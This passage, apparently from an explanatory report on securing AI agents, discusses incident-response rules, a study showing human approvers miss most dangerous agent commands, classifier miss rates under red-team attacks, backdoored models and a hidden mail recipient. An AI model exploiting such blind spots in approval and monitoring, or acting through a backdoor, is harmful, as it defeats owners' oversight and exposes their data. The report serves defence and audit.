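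The firm may need to look beyond AI guidance for the rest of its response plan. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 for incidents with AI agents. The agencies recommend ways to stop an agent quickly, but they define a "control incident" to include only actions that nobody instructed. They treat a deliberately backdoored model's actions as instructed, so a theft through a backdoor would normally count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

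### Do people keep reading approval requests?

People asked to approve an agent's actions mostly fail to catch dangerous ones, according to the best available experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

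An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

Anthropic used these results to support letting the classifier approve commands by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone protecting an inbox. But that doesn't explain why they did so much worse later in a session.

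Anthropic's data on real users is consistent with this. Users approve 97% of requests, which proves little by itself because most requests are harmless, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting work. NIST also warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without thinking, and mentions plan approval as a possible remedy. An approved plan protects the owner only if the agent program stops the agent from going beyond it.

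Even a careful reader can judge only what the request shows, and the extra recipient in postmark-mcp didn't appear there. The architects' drafts folder avoids this problem because an employee opens the finished message in an ordinary mail program, checks the recipients, including any blind copies, and sends it. This takes a little longer, but employees have other reasons to read a letter before it goes to a client.

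A classifier is still useful for the many small actions that nobody will read, but it will miss some attacks. Ideally, it comes from a different supplier than the agent, so that one dishonest company doesn't control both. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tried to get synthetic attacks past Anthropic's classifier, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

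### Who can afford which checks

An individual is unlikely to do 40 test runs after every update. A few setup choices made in one evening would probably help more: a separate mailbox, no permission to send, a model from its original maker, as few skills as possible, and a short wait before installing updates. NIST admits that consumers have fewer good options than companies, and argues that the secure way to use an agent also has to be the easy way.

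A company can do the whole audit, run a proxy and make one person responsible for each agent. The architects might need outside help to set this up, but they wouldn't need a security department. A larger company can also pay people to attack its agents and to investigate alarms every day. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix says in IT Brew that he lets his agents connect only to specific targets, not the whole internet.

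A registry can do an audit once, so thousands of users don't each have to repeat it. At SkillDetonate's speed, testing 17,000 skills a month, each under 40 sets of conditions, would take about 40 machines, which a large registry could afford. A model registry could also run the weight comparison from the SilentCall study, which few owners could do themselves.

Model developers can check their training data and sign their weights and templates. The Australian Signals Directorate asks agent developers to give each agent its own identity, record its actions by default and make it possible to return to an earlier version. A well-funded company can build all of this, but a volunteer who maintains an agent program in their spare time probably can't unless the companies that use it contribute money or code.
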